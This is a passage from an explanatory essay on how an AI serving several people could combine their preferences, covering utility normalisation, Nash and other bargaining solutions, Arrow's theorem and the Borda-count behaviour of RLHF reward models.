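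The main condition they weaken is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. They drop the part that prevents the strength of people's preferences from affecting the group's ranking. The abstract opens with a quotation that gives the reason, which is that we can't establish that one person's preference between two options is stronger than another's without knowing how each of them compares those options with others. Alice's choices show that half a cake is two thirds of the way up her scale only because there is a whole cake and no cake to compare it with.

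This causes a problem when the set of options changes. Suppose the robot could also spend Saturday throwing Alice's books out of the window. That option is worth (−30, 0), and nobody would choose it because (6, 5) is better for both people. But Alice's utilities now run from −30 to 10, so the rule divides them by 40.

| Option | Score with three options | Score with four options |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
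| (0, 8) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 |
| (6, 5) | 0.6 + 0.625 = 1.225 | 0.9 + 0.625 = 1.525 |
| (−30, 0) | not available | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The robot switches from (6, 5) to (0, 8), although neither Alice nor Bob has changed their preference between those two options. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It doesn't violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, because the robot maximises a weighted sum in both cases. The robot switches because Alice's weight falls from 1/10 to 1/40 while Bob's stays at 1/8. Her weight falls, and she loses influence over an ordinary Saturday, because the possible outcomes include something terrible for her and nothing comparable for Bob.

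Rescaling for every new set of options can also give the robot circular preferences. With only two options, each person who has a preference gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so adding the scores is the same as counting votes. Suppose there are three plans, and from best to worst Alice ranks them A, B, C; Bob ranks them B, C, A; and Bob's sister ranks them C, A, B. When the robot compares two plans at a time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

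### Variance normalisation

Writers disagree about whether any one normalisation is the right one. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if utilities measure strength of preference, the zero-one rule is the only way to compare them. Sen thought it no fairer than some alternatives, such as setting each person's worst option to 0 and making their utilities for all the options add up to 1.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord report both views and reject them in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They reject Sen's alternative because it treats mirror-image preferences differently. If Alice likes two of three options equally and Bob likes only the third, each of Alice's favourites scores 1/2 and Bob's scores 1, so Bob's favourite wins.

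Their main subject is a single agent who is unsure which moral theory is true. Such an agent can multiply each theory's score for an action by the probability that the theory is correct and add up the results. As with Alice and Bob, nothing determines how a unit on one theory's scale compares with a unit on another's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for a normalisation that gives equally probable theories "equal say" in the decision.

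They argue that range normalisation fails this test. Sophie gives 99% probability to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and almost nothing else matters. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, the lie counts for the full width of the second theory's scale, while her family's lives count for less than a billionth of the utilitarian scale. She should therefore tell the truth, even if she gave the second theory only a 0.000001% chance of being right.

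*Variance normalisation* instead divides each set of utilities by its standard deviation, so that they all have a variance of 1. Theories that put nearly every option at one of two extremes have a large variance for their range, so this method shrinks them more than it shrinks theories with a few rare extremes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two formal arguments for it:

- **Distance from indifference.** A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the decision. If we plot each theory as a point, with one coordinate for its score on each option, its distance from the nearest such indifferent theory is proportional to its standard deviation. Equal distance therefore means equal variance.
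- **Voting power.** Suppose we slightly raise a theory's probability without knowing how the agent divides the rest. The theory's "say" is the expected improvement in the agent's decisions, as judged by that theory. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes this improvement equal for all theories when the same normalisation also measures the improvement.

Both arguments depend on a choice that somebody could reasonably make differently. The first uses straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports range normalisation. The second counts the size of the improvement as well as the chance of changing the decision. If only the chance counts, the result is a third method, which equalises the average difference between two randomly chosen options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think their choices are the most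 natural but call the conclusion tentative.

Variance normalisation does not solve the Saturday problem if the robot calculates the variances from the options on offer. With three equally weighted options, the standard deviations are about 4.1 for Alice and 3.3 for Bob, and the robot chooses (6, 5). With the books added, the standard deviations are about 15.7 and 3.4, and the robot again switches to (0, 8).

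Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to set the scales once, using every set of options the agent might face and the probability, before any evidence comes in, of facing each one. This stops the cycles, and it also allows some decisions to matter more than others under a given theory. They concede that this approach is much harder to use, but their aim is to describe what would be right, whereas a robot's designers need a procedure. The designers would have to draw up the list of possibilities themselves, and every additional disaster they imagined for Alice would lower her weight in all the robot's decisions.

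"Equal say" may suit people better than theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. This objection doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, because they are people. But equal say ignores the fact that one person may need more than another.

### Exaggeration and utility monsters

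If the robot adds up the numbers that people report, Alice can get her favourite Saturday by multiplying hers by ten. Normalisation prevents this, but she can still gain by misreporting how her options compare. When throwing out her books is possible, an honest report leads the robot to choose (0, 8), which gives her a utility of 0. If she claims that losing her books is no worse than (0, 8), her utilities run from 0 to 10 again, and the robot chooses (6, 5). She gains 6 because hiding how much she dreads losing her books makes her other preferences look stronger than they are. The same lie works under variance normalisation. Voters who misreport their rankings create a similar problem.

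Even if everyone is honest, one person's stakes can be large enough to outweigh everyone else's. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such a person a utility monster. If Bob's utilities were 1,000 times larger and the robot used them without rescaling, (0, 8) would be worth 8,000 and Alice's preferences would almost never matter. But the units are arbitrary, so large numbers alone don't make Bob a utility monster. He is one only if some further comparison, perhaps of how much pleasure or suffering each person feels, shows that his stakes are greater.

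Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that fairness might justify scaling down a utility monster's utilities even if the comparison is accurate. Any normalisation that does this will also scale down somebody with an urgent need. Suppose Alice would slightly prefer a cooler flat and Bob has an illness that makes cold dangerous. If the robot applies range normalisation to the thermostat alone, they count equally. Normalising across all decisions would give Bob more influence over the thermostat, but only by giving him less over everything else. The rule cannot distinguish a greedy person from a sick one, because it uses only the pattern of each person's preferences.

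Bargaining solutions can avoid a common scale, but they need a disagreement point instead. Developers who train a language model on several rewards also have to decide how to normalise them. When utilities come from preferences alone, writers on both sides of these debates accept that the preferences do not determine the scale. Choosing a scale for Alice and Bob is a moral or political decision about how much each person's gains should count. The mathematics can show the consequences of that choice, such as how much influence Alice would lose if her books were at risk, but the people who share the robot still have to decide whether they are acceptable.

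## How does bargaining choose among efficient compromises?

Alice and Bob could compare what each would get from an agreement with what each would get without one, instead of putting their utilities on a common scale. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out what two people should expect if they reason this way. His bargainers are rational and equally skilled, and each knows the other's preferences completely. More than one way of cooperating would benefit them both.

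A bargaining problem consists of a set of attainable utility pairs, including those attainable only through a lottery, and a disagreement point. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that selects one pair from the set. Economists can use such a rule to predict how a negotiation will end, and a robot's designers can use it as an arbitrator would, to choose a compromise on everyone's behalf. An argument for one use may not support the other.

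### Nash's conditions

Nash's theory amounts to four conditions on the rule:

- It never selects a result if another would be better for both people (*efficiency*, in its weak form).
- Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not affect which option it selects (*scale invariance*).
- If the attainable gains look the same after the two people swap places, both people gain the same amount (*symmetry*).
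- If some options disappear but the selected one remains, and the disagreement point stays the same, the rule still selects that option (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns what a group selects when some of the other options are removed. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other possible bargains, and that this promise should not change what they think is fair. Arrow's condition of the same name concerns how a group ranks two options.

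Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the result with the highest *Nash product*,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are Alice's and Bob's utilities and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if they disagree. The rule must also exclude any result that leaves someone below the disagreement point. As *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a post on LessWrong, points out, two losses multiply to a positive number, so without this restriction the robot might choose a plan that harmed both people.

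If Alice and Bob get no cake unless they agree, the disagreement point is (0, 0). Cutting the cake in half gives each of them a utility of 20, and the product, 20 × 20 = 400, is higher than for any other option or lottery. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten would multiply every product by ten, so the same option would still have the highest product.

The rule also handles the Saturday example, where the option of throwing out Alice's books changed the result under range normalisation. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the robot chooses (6, 5) whether or not that option is available. The option matters only if throwing out the books is part of what happens when Alice and Bob disagree.

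### Why the conditions lead to a product

Suppose Alice also owns an old robot, which has an even chance of bringing home a whole cake for her if she and Bob can't agree. Disagreement is now worth 15 to her and still 0 to Bob. Cutting the shared cake in half gives Alice a gain of 5 and Bob a gain of 20, with a product of 100. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of the whole cake for Alice and a 3/4 chance of half each is worth 22.5 to Alice and 15 to Bob. Their gains are then 7.5 and 15, with a product of 112.5, and no other lottery gives a higher product.

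Nash's proof begins by changing the units so that both gains at this point equal 1. For the cake, we divide Alice's gains by 7.5 and Bob's by 15, which scale invariance allows. The two gains then add up to 2 whether Alice gets the whole cake, which produces (2, 0), or the cake is cut in half, which produces (2/3, 4/3).

No attainable pair can add up to more than 2. Near (1, 1), a small change affects the product by almost the same amount as it affects the sum. If some attainable pair had a higher sum, a lottery with a small enough chance of that pair, and (1, 1) otherwise, would average out to a pair whose product is above 1. This contradicts the assumption that (1, 1) has the highest product.

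Nash then adds imaginary options until the attainable set fills a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where gains add up to 2. In this square, symmetry requires equal gains and efficiency requires the highest equal gains, so the solution is (1, 1). That point is still available when the imaginary options are removed, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the solution. In the original units, it is the lottery worth (22.5, 15).

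### The weights implied by the solution

The proof also shows which weighted sum the solution maximises. In the new units it maximises the plain sum of the gains, so in the original units it maximises

u₁/7.5 + u₂/15.

In any bargaining problem, each person's implied weight is one divided by that person's gain. If the gains at the solution are g₁ and g₂, a small change that adds a to Alice's utility and b to Bob's changes the product of the gains by about g₂a + g₁b, which equals g₁g₂(a/g₁ + b/g₂). No available change can make this positive, so the solution maximises u₁/g₁ + u₂/g₂. Someone who gains a lot from the agreement therefore gets a low weight.

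Nash's example shows how the weights affect a trade. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can swap goods but have no money. At the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so their weights are 1/12 and 1/5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so with equal weights Bill would keep it. Jack gets it because its weighted value is 1/5 to him and only 2/12 to Bill.

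Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* uses the same kind of calculation in reverse, starting with an efficient outcome and working out how much weight each party had. Nash-MTL, a method for training one model on several tasks, calculates such weights during training.

The weights alone do not always determine the solution. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), Alice and Bob each gain 20 from the cake, so their weights are equal, and a robot given equal weights would also cut the cake in half. With a disagreement point of (15, 0), Alice's weight is twice Bob's. At that ratio, as before, giving her the whole cake ties with cutting it in half and with every lottery between the two, so the robot also needs the lottery probabilities that maximise the product of their gains.

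In the rescaled units, the Nash solution gives everyone a gain of exactly 1, and no available result has a higher total. It therefore maximises both the sum of gains and the smallest gain in those units. If Alice and Bob already have comparable scales, these two aims can conflict. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim that the solution is then a compromise between them that favours the sum.

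### Two other bargaining solutions

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of four conditions leads to a different solution. This solution first finds the largest gain each person could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. It then gives each person the same fraction of their own largest gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The *egalitarian solution* instead gives everyone the same gain, as large as possible.

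All three rules cut the cake in half when the disagreement point is (0, 0). When it is (15, 0), they choose different lotteries between giving Alice the whole cake and cutting it in half:

| Rule | Chance that Alice gets the whole cake | Utilities | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 25% | (22.5, 15) | 7.5 and 15 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | about 36% | (23.6, 12.9) | 8.6 and 12.9 |
| Egalitarian | 50% | (25, 10) | 10 and 10 |

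Alice can gain at most 15, and Bob at most 22.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 4/7 of their maximum gain. All three lotteries tie under the 2:1 weighting, so the rules differ in how they break a tie, not in the weights.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition called *monotonicity*. Suppose new options appear and, for every utility Alice might get, the most Bob can get is at least as high as before. Monotonicity requires that Bob not end up with less than he did before. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose disagreement is worth 0 to both, and the robot can now buy a box of two puddings instead of the cake, worth 30 to Alice and 18 to Bob. For any utility Alice might get, Bob can now do at least as well as before, and usually better. But the product of their utilities from the puddings is 540, the highest available,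 so the Nash solution selects the puddings and Bob's utility falls from 20 to 18. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would use a lottery that gives each of them an expected utility of about 21.4.

The egalitarian solution keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives but gives up scale invariance. If we multiply Alice's utilities by ten, equalising the gains gives her about 17.1 on her original scale instead of 25. Designers can use this rule only if they already have a way to compare utilities.

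Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, explains that Nash's independence condition has attracted much criticism because it requires the solution to stay the same when an option nobody would have chosen is removed, even if the removal greatly changes the parties' bargaining power. Nakamura applies the condition only when all parties have the same highest attainable gain, both before and after options are removed. Together with standard conditions, this weaker version leads to a family of rules with the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions at its two extremes.

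Nakamura also notes that this criticism fails if the parties already agree on how to measure the group's welfare, and that scale invariance is then the doubtful condition. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether the robot should imitate a negotiation or do what is best for the household by some other standard.

### How caution and impatience affect the split

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, and both get nothing if they disagree. Alice is neutral about risk, so her utility is the number of dollars she receives. Bob is cautious, and his utility is the square root of his dollars. He would be just as happy with a certain $25 as with a coin toss for $100, since √25 is half of √100.

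If Alice gets x dollars, the Nash product is x × √(100 − x), which is highest when x is about 66.67, so Alice gets two thirds of the money and Bob gets one third. Two people with the same attitude to risk, whether neutral or cautious, would have got $50 each. Bob also loses out under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but by less, getting about $38.

A negotiation could produce the same result. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives the solution a second time, from a model of negotiation in which each party chooses its own moves. In a later model by Ariel Rubinstein (1982), included in the collection *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games*, the parties take turns making offers. The party receiving an offer can accept it or wait one round and make a counter-offer, but each round of delay multiplies the value of any agreement by the discount factor γ.

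In equilibrium, each person offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Suppose Alice's offer would give them utilities (a₁, b₁) and Bob's would give them (a₂, b₂). Bob will accept b₁ if it equals γb₂, which is what his own offer is worth to him one round later. In the same way, a₂ equals γa₁. Multiplying these out gives

a₁b₁ = γa₁b₂ = a₂b₂,

so the two offers have the same Nash product. They lie on either side of the point where the product is highest, and as γ approaches 1 they meet there.

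With γ = 0.9, Alice would propose keeping about $70 of the $100, and Bob would offer her about $63. With γ = 0.99, the two proposals would give her about $67.00 and $66.30. As both people become more patient, it matters less who goes first, and the split approaches the Nash solution.

This assumes that Alice and Bob are equally patient. If Bob is less patient, he gets less. The result then approaches the compromise that maximizes a *weighted Nash product*, in which each person's gain is raised to a power before the gains are multiplied. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests using such powers when some parties have more votes than others, as shareholders can.

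The model gives designers good reason to expect real bargainers who are patient and well-informed to reach the Nash split, but little reason to call that split fair. Bob gets a third of the money because he dislikes risk, which an arbitrator could reasonably consider irrelevant to how much he deserves. The Nash split also gives Bob a reason to lie, since he gets $50 if he persuades the robot that he is risk-neutral. Crawford and Varian (1979) and Sobel (1981) studied this sort of distortion.

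### What happens to a shared AI if nobody agrees?

The disagreement point may be obvious when two people bargain over a cake, but someone has to choose it for an AI system that does not yet exist. That choice can matter as much as the choice of weights in a fixed-weight system.

The disagreement point could be that no system exists and everyone carries on without it, which suits a household deciding whether to buy its first robot. If the parties could afford separate systems, a more realistic disagreement point is what each would get from its own. Alice's old robot, for example, raised her utility from 20 to 22.5 and lowered Bob's from 20 to 15. Among nations, the same rule would favour whichever could build the better system alone or would suffer less from the arms race that Critch and Russell fear. A powerful nation may not sign otherwise, but the rule carries existing inequalities into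 the agreement.

The status quo is easier to observe than what would happen if negotiations failed. Bargaining from it protects what people already have, including anything they acquired unfairly. It may also be out of date by the time the system starts, since people who refuse to share an AI may not go on living as before.

The disagreement point can be a *random dictator*, a lottery that picks one person and has the system do whatever that person likes best. In the cake example, this lottery is worth 15 to each person, and the Nash solution is again to cut the cake in half. This disagreement point doesn't require comparable scales or a forecast of what people would do without an agreement. But it makes everyone's starting position depend on what the others would do with complete power.

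In the Saturday example, with all four options on the list, the random dictator is worth (5, 4), because Alice would choose (10, 0) and Bob would choose (0, 8). The Nash solution is then (6, 5). Suppose Bob falsely claims that he would most like to throw out Alice's books, and that this would be worth 9 to him. The random dictator is now worth −10 to Alice. The robot chooses (0, 8), because among the options that leave both people above the disagreement point, it has the highest product of their gains over that point. By pretending to want something terrible for Alice, Bob has raised his true utility from 5 to 8.

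The Nash product extends easily to any number of gains, but with three or more principals, some might still cooperate if another refuses to join. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* assumes that unless everyone agrees, each party acts alone. The post acknowledges that this is a simplification and that factions need much more investigation. Among nations, a coalition that leaves some out seems at least as likely as every nation acting alone.

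### Threats and side payments

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. Without that assumption, the Nash solution can reward threats. Suppose the disagreement point for the cake is (0, 0), but Bob then threatens to break something of Alice's, worth 30 to her, if they can't agree. The disagreement point moves to (−30, 0) and the solution moves from (20, 20) to (15, 22.5), so Bob gains 2.5 without carrying out the threat.

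In this case a threat to destroy something worth 20 or less would have changed nothing, because the frontier has a corner at (20, 20). On a smoothly curved frontier, even a small threat moves the solution. Designers can try to prevent this by setting a disagreement point in which nobody harms anyone else, but then they must decide what counts as harm. Refusing to share a robot is presumably acceptable and smashing a vase is not, but withdrawing from a trade agreement is harder to classify.

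Leaving payments out of the model can also distort the result. Another LessWrong post, *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, gives an example in which two people, also called Alice and Bob, must agree on how to split 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can divide only the tokens, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 each, so Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million.

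This is wasteful if Bob can pay Alice. He could buy her 50 tokens for $100 million and exchange them for $500 million, leaving both much better off. With payments included, the attainable results form a straight line, and both solutions give Bob all the tokens and divide the $1 billion equally. The earlier solutions were efficient only among the options in the model, which left out the best ones because it didn't include payments.

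Payments change the outcome of Nash's barter example too. If the figures for Bill and Jack were amounts of money, and both had cash to spend, the best plan would be to give each item to whoever valued it more and then use a payment to split the gain equally. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9. Without payments, Bill gained 12 and Jack 5.

One reader of the post on side payments objected that splitting the billion equally gives Bob no credit for his far better exchange rate. The reply was that the money exists only if both people agree, and that Bob got his exchange rate by luck. If he had paid for it, he should first recover his costs. This is a reasonable defence of the equal split, but it holds only if neither person has any claim to the tokens without the other's agreement.

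Payments can't settle every disagreement, and they may be costly to make. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* extends the bargaining model to cover transfers of utility at some cost, with free transfers and no transfers as the two extremes. A household robot could use chores as payment between the people it serves, but two principals who disagree about whether an AI should be allowed to deceive people may have nothing comparable to exchange.

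### A coin toss for something nobody can divide

A robot that evaluates every choice by its Nash product violates the expected-utility axioms. This is the main objection to using the product as a group's utility function.

Diamond criticized Harsanyi using a case in which one indivisible good must go to either Alice or Bob, who have equal claims to it. Society is therefore indifferent between giving it to Alice, with utilities (1, 0), and giving it to Bob, with utilities (0, 1). By the independence axiom, society must also be indifferent between either of these and a fair coin toss. But Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a chance. The Nash product also ranks the toss higher. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the toss has expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5) and a product of 0.25, while giving the good to either person for certain has a product of 0.

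Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for others should meet a higher standard of rationality than people who decide for themselves, so society is not exempt from the axioms. A supporter of his view can add that tossing a coin often has good effects, such as preventing favouritism and resentment. These effects belong in Alice's and Bob's utilities, and once they are included, a weighted sum can favour the toss without any special concern for lotteries.

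This answer is convincing when Alice and Bob care about how the robot decides. If they care only about who gets the good, Diamond's intuition remains, and no weighted sum can reproduce it. However, the product goes well beyond that intuition. Suppose the only alternative to giving the good to Alice is a faulty machine that destroys it 99 times out of 100 and otherwise gives it to one of them at random. The machine gives each of them an expected utility of 0.005, for a product of 0.000025. Giving the good to Alice leaves Bob with 0, so its product is 0 and the robot prefers the machine.

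A robot that prefers a coin toss also has to remember that it has tossed the coin. If Alice wins, the robot could give her the good or toss again, and tossing again has the higher Nash product. The robot can stop only if it treats the first result as final. The same problem arises more generally when parties bargain afresh at every step.

### Geometric averaging

In a series of posts called *Geometric Rationality*, Scott Garrabrant argues that the group is right to violate the independence axiom. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains and extends this view. The *geometric average* of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the geometric average of everyone's gains.

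Garrabrant's argument starts from a thought experiment that Harsanyi also used, in which someone chooses for a group without knowing which member they will be. Harsanyi's chooser takes the ordinary average of everyone's expected utility, while Garrabrant's takes the geometric average. The thought experiment doesn't determine which average to use. The geometric average has the practical advantage of not needing a common unit of utility, but it still needs a zero point for each person. Garrabrant regards the zero point as a serious gap in the theory, because over time people can lose what they have as well as gain.

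Garrabrant's main example is a married couple deciding where to live. If the choice is between Boston and Atlanta, they prefer Boston, which suits the husband. When there is also a chance of moving to San Francisco, which he would like much more, they decide to move to Atlanta if San Francisco falls through. This violates independence, because the chance of San Francisco is the same under both plans but reverses their preference.

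Suppose, for example, that the husband's gains over staying put are 1 in Atlanta, 4 in Boston and 20 in San Francisco, and the wife's are 3, 2 and 2. The product of their gains is 8 in Boston and 3 in Atlanta. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that they can move to San Francisco. If Boston is the fallback, their expected gains are 16.8 and 2, with a product of 33.6. If Atlanta is the fallback, their expected gains are 16.2 and 2.2, with a product of about 35.6. The chance of San Francisco already gives the husband a large expected gain, so the fallback favours the wife.

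The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple. Once San Francisco is no longer an option, a stranger could offer to let them move to Boston for a small fee, and they would apparently pay it, since they prefer Boston to Atlanta. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse because they remember why they chose Atlanta. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes this as wise, but raises the concern that such an agent has to keep track of its earlier plans instead of treating each decision separately.

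The fixed weights implied by the Nash solution remove much of this worry. The couple's plan gives the husband a weight of 1/16.2 and the wife a weight of 1/2.2. San Francisco then scores highest when it is available, and when it isn't, Atlanta scores 1.43 and beats Boston, which scores 1.16. An agent that maximised this weighted sum would carry out the whole plan, satisfy the independence axiom and refuse the stranger's offer. The couple violate the axiom only when they set the weights, which depend on everything that might happen. An AI could therefore use the Nash product once, to choose its weights at the start, and then act as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. It would need further instructions only where options tie, as they do in Diamond's example. This approach also relies on the husband and wife agreeing on the 80% figure.

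Taking logarithms does not make the Nash solution satisfy the axioms. It turns the product of people's expected gains into a sum of the logarithms of those expected gains, and that sum is not itself the expected value of anything. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* nevertheless suggests that logarithms would turn a geometric group into an expected-utility maximiser. This does work for a single gamble. *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* explains that maximising the geometric average is then mathematically the same as maximising the expected logarithm of utility, although the two ideas may express different intuitions.

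As with Tchebycheff scalarisation, the choice depends on whether the robot applies the formula before or after a lottery. In the earlier choice between (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the Nash solution is a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). A robot that took logarithms of the final outcomes would satisfy the axioms, but it would choose (4, 4), which both people like less than the coin toss.

*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* uses another of Garrabrant's ideas to argue that a group can violate independence and still be effective. It offers an economy as a possible example. Someone who cares about a possible event may spend money preparing for it and so have less influence if the event does not happen. What the economy as a whole promotes in that case depends on how likely the event seemed beforehand. The example supports the claim that such a group can be stable and productive, but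 it is weak evidence about how to design a single decision-maker, because an economy does not have one.

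## What can be recovered when people only give rankings?

Weighted sums and bargaining solutions need utilities, or at least choices between gambles, but developers who train language models usually have neither. They show an annotator two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and collect many comparisons from many people. Each comparison shows which answer the annotator prefers, but very little about how strongly they prefer it.

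Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Sixty prefer A by 1 unit of utility and forty prefer B by 10, on a scale that everyone accepts as comparable. A wins a majority vote, but B has the higher total utility, because choosing B over A means the sixty lose 60 units together and the forty gain 400. If the forty had preferred B by only 1 unit, A would have had the higher total, but the votes would have been the same.

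Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this limit. If people always choose the answer they prefer, no deterministic method can reliably rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but does great harm to the students who need the grant.

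### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all four of these conditions:

- The rule produces a complete and transitive ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
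- Nobody is a dictator.

Majority voting between pairs violates the first condition because it can produce a cycle, as it did with the three plans that Alice, Bob and Bob's sister ranked. The *Borda count* gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. It always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose three people rank A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank B, A, C. A gets 8 points and B gets 7. If those two change their ranking to B, C, A, then A drops to 6 points and B stays at 7. B now ranks above A, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

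Asking people for utilities instead of rankings does not solve the problem by itself. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if rescaling one person's utilities must never change the group's ranking. Suppose Alice gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 0. Rescaling can turn them into 1 and 0, or into 1,000 and 999, but it cannot reverse their order. Under independence, the rule also cannot measure the gap between A and B by comparing it with her utility for a third option. The rule can therefore use only the order, and Arrow's theorem applies.

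### Why Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict Arrow's

Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't contradict Arrow's impossibility theorem, even though it ranks everything, respects unanimity and need not have a dictator. Arrow's theorem is about a rule that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and its independence condition restricts how the group's ranking may vary from one combination to another. Harsanyi's theorem gives weights for a single set of utility functions, and its premises allow the weights to change if people's preferences change.

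The two theorems conflict only if designers turn the weighted sum into a rule for every case. Suppose they put everyone's utilities on a common scale and always add them up. The group then prefers B when the forty prefer it by 10 units, and A when they prefer B by only 1, even though everyone's ranking is the same in both cases. Arrow's conditions don't allow the group's preference to change when no one's ranking has changed. Designers can avoid a dictator by comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences, but rankings don't contain that information.

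### Strategic voting

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that voting rules also give people reasons to lie. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one person is a dictator or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. In the Borda example, the two people who rank B, A, C can make B win by falsely ranking A last.

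Each way around the theorem has a drawback. A random dictator gives nobody a reason to lie, but the result can be wasteful, as it was with the cake. If the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, choosing the median favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie. This might work for the length of a chatbot's answers but not for their content. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, lists such restrictions on preferences as a way around the theorem, along with scoring rules and mechanism design. Mechanism design can use payments to make honesty worthwhile, but an annotator who wants to influence a widely used model may care more about the result than about the payment.

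### The voting rule inside a reward model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. To fit the rewards, they usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that an annotator chooses answer a over answer b is

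P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. They pool everyone's comparisons as if one slightly inconsistent person had made them all.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, which in this setting is an answer's average chance of winning a comparison. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can assign any reward to any answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so an answer with more wins must have a higher reward.

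Suppose again that three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward even though a majority prefers A to both B and C. If C is a slightly worse copy of B, B comes first only because the developers happened to sample two similar answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a result that suitably reweighting the training loss can make the rewards robust to such copies.

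The Borda count also implicitly compares different people's utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers, then averages these percentiles across people. A student who can't afford college without the Pell Grant can rank information about it first, but that choice counts no more than another student's mild favourite. The researchers note that this may be good or bad, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if annotators' differences amount to similar random noise on every answer. The ranking can go wrong when people disagree much more about some answers than about others.

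The paper's remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a range of scores, so developers can see where annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that used the low end of each answer's range did so 13.4% of the time. It picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

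### When a reward model overrules everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets more points. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that reward models can violate even this property. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, as when developers fix most of a network and train only its last layer. Such a model cannot produce every possible ranking.

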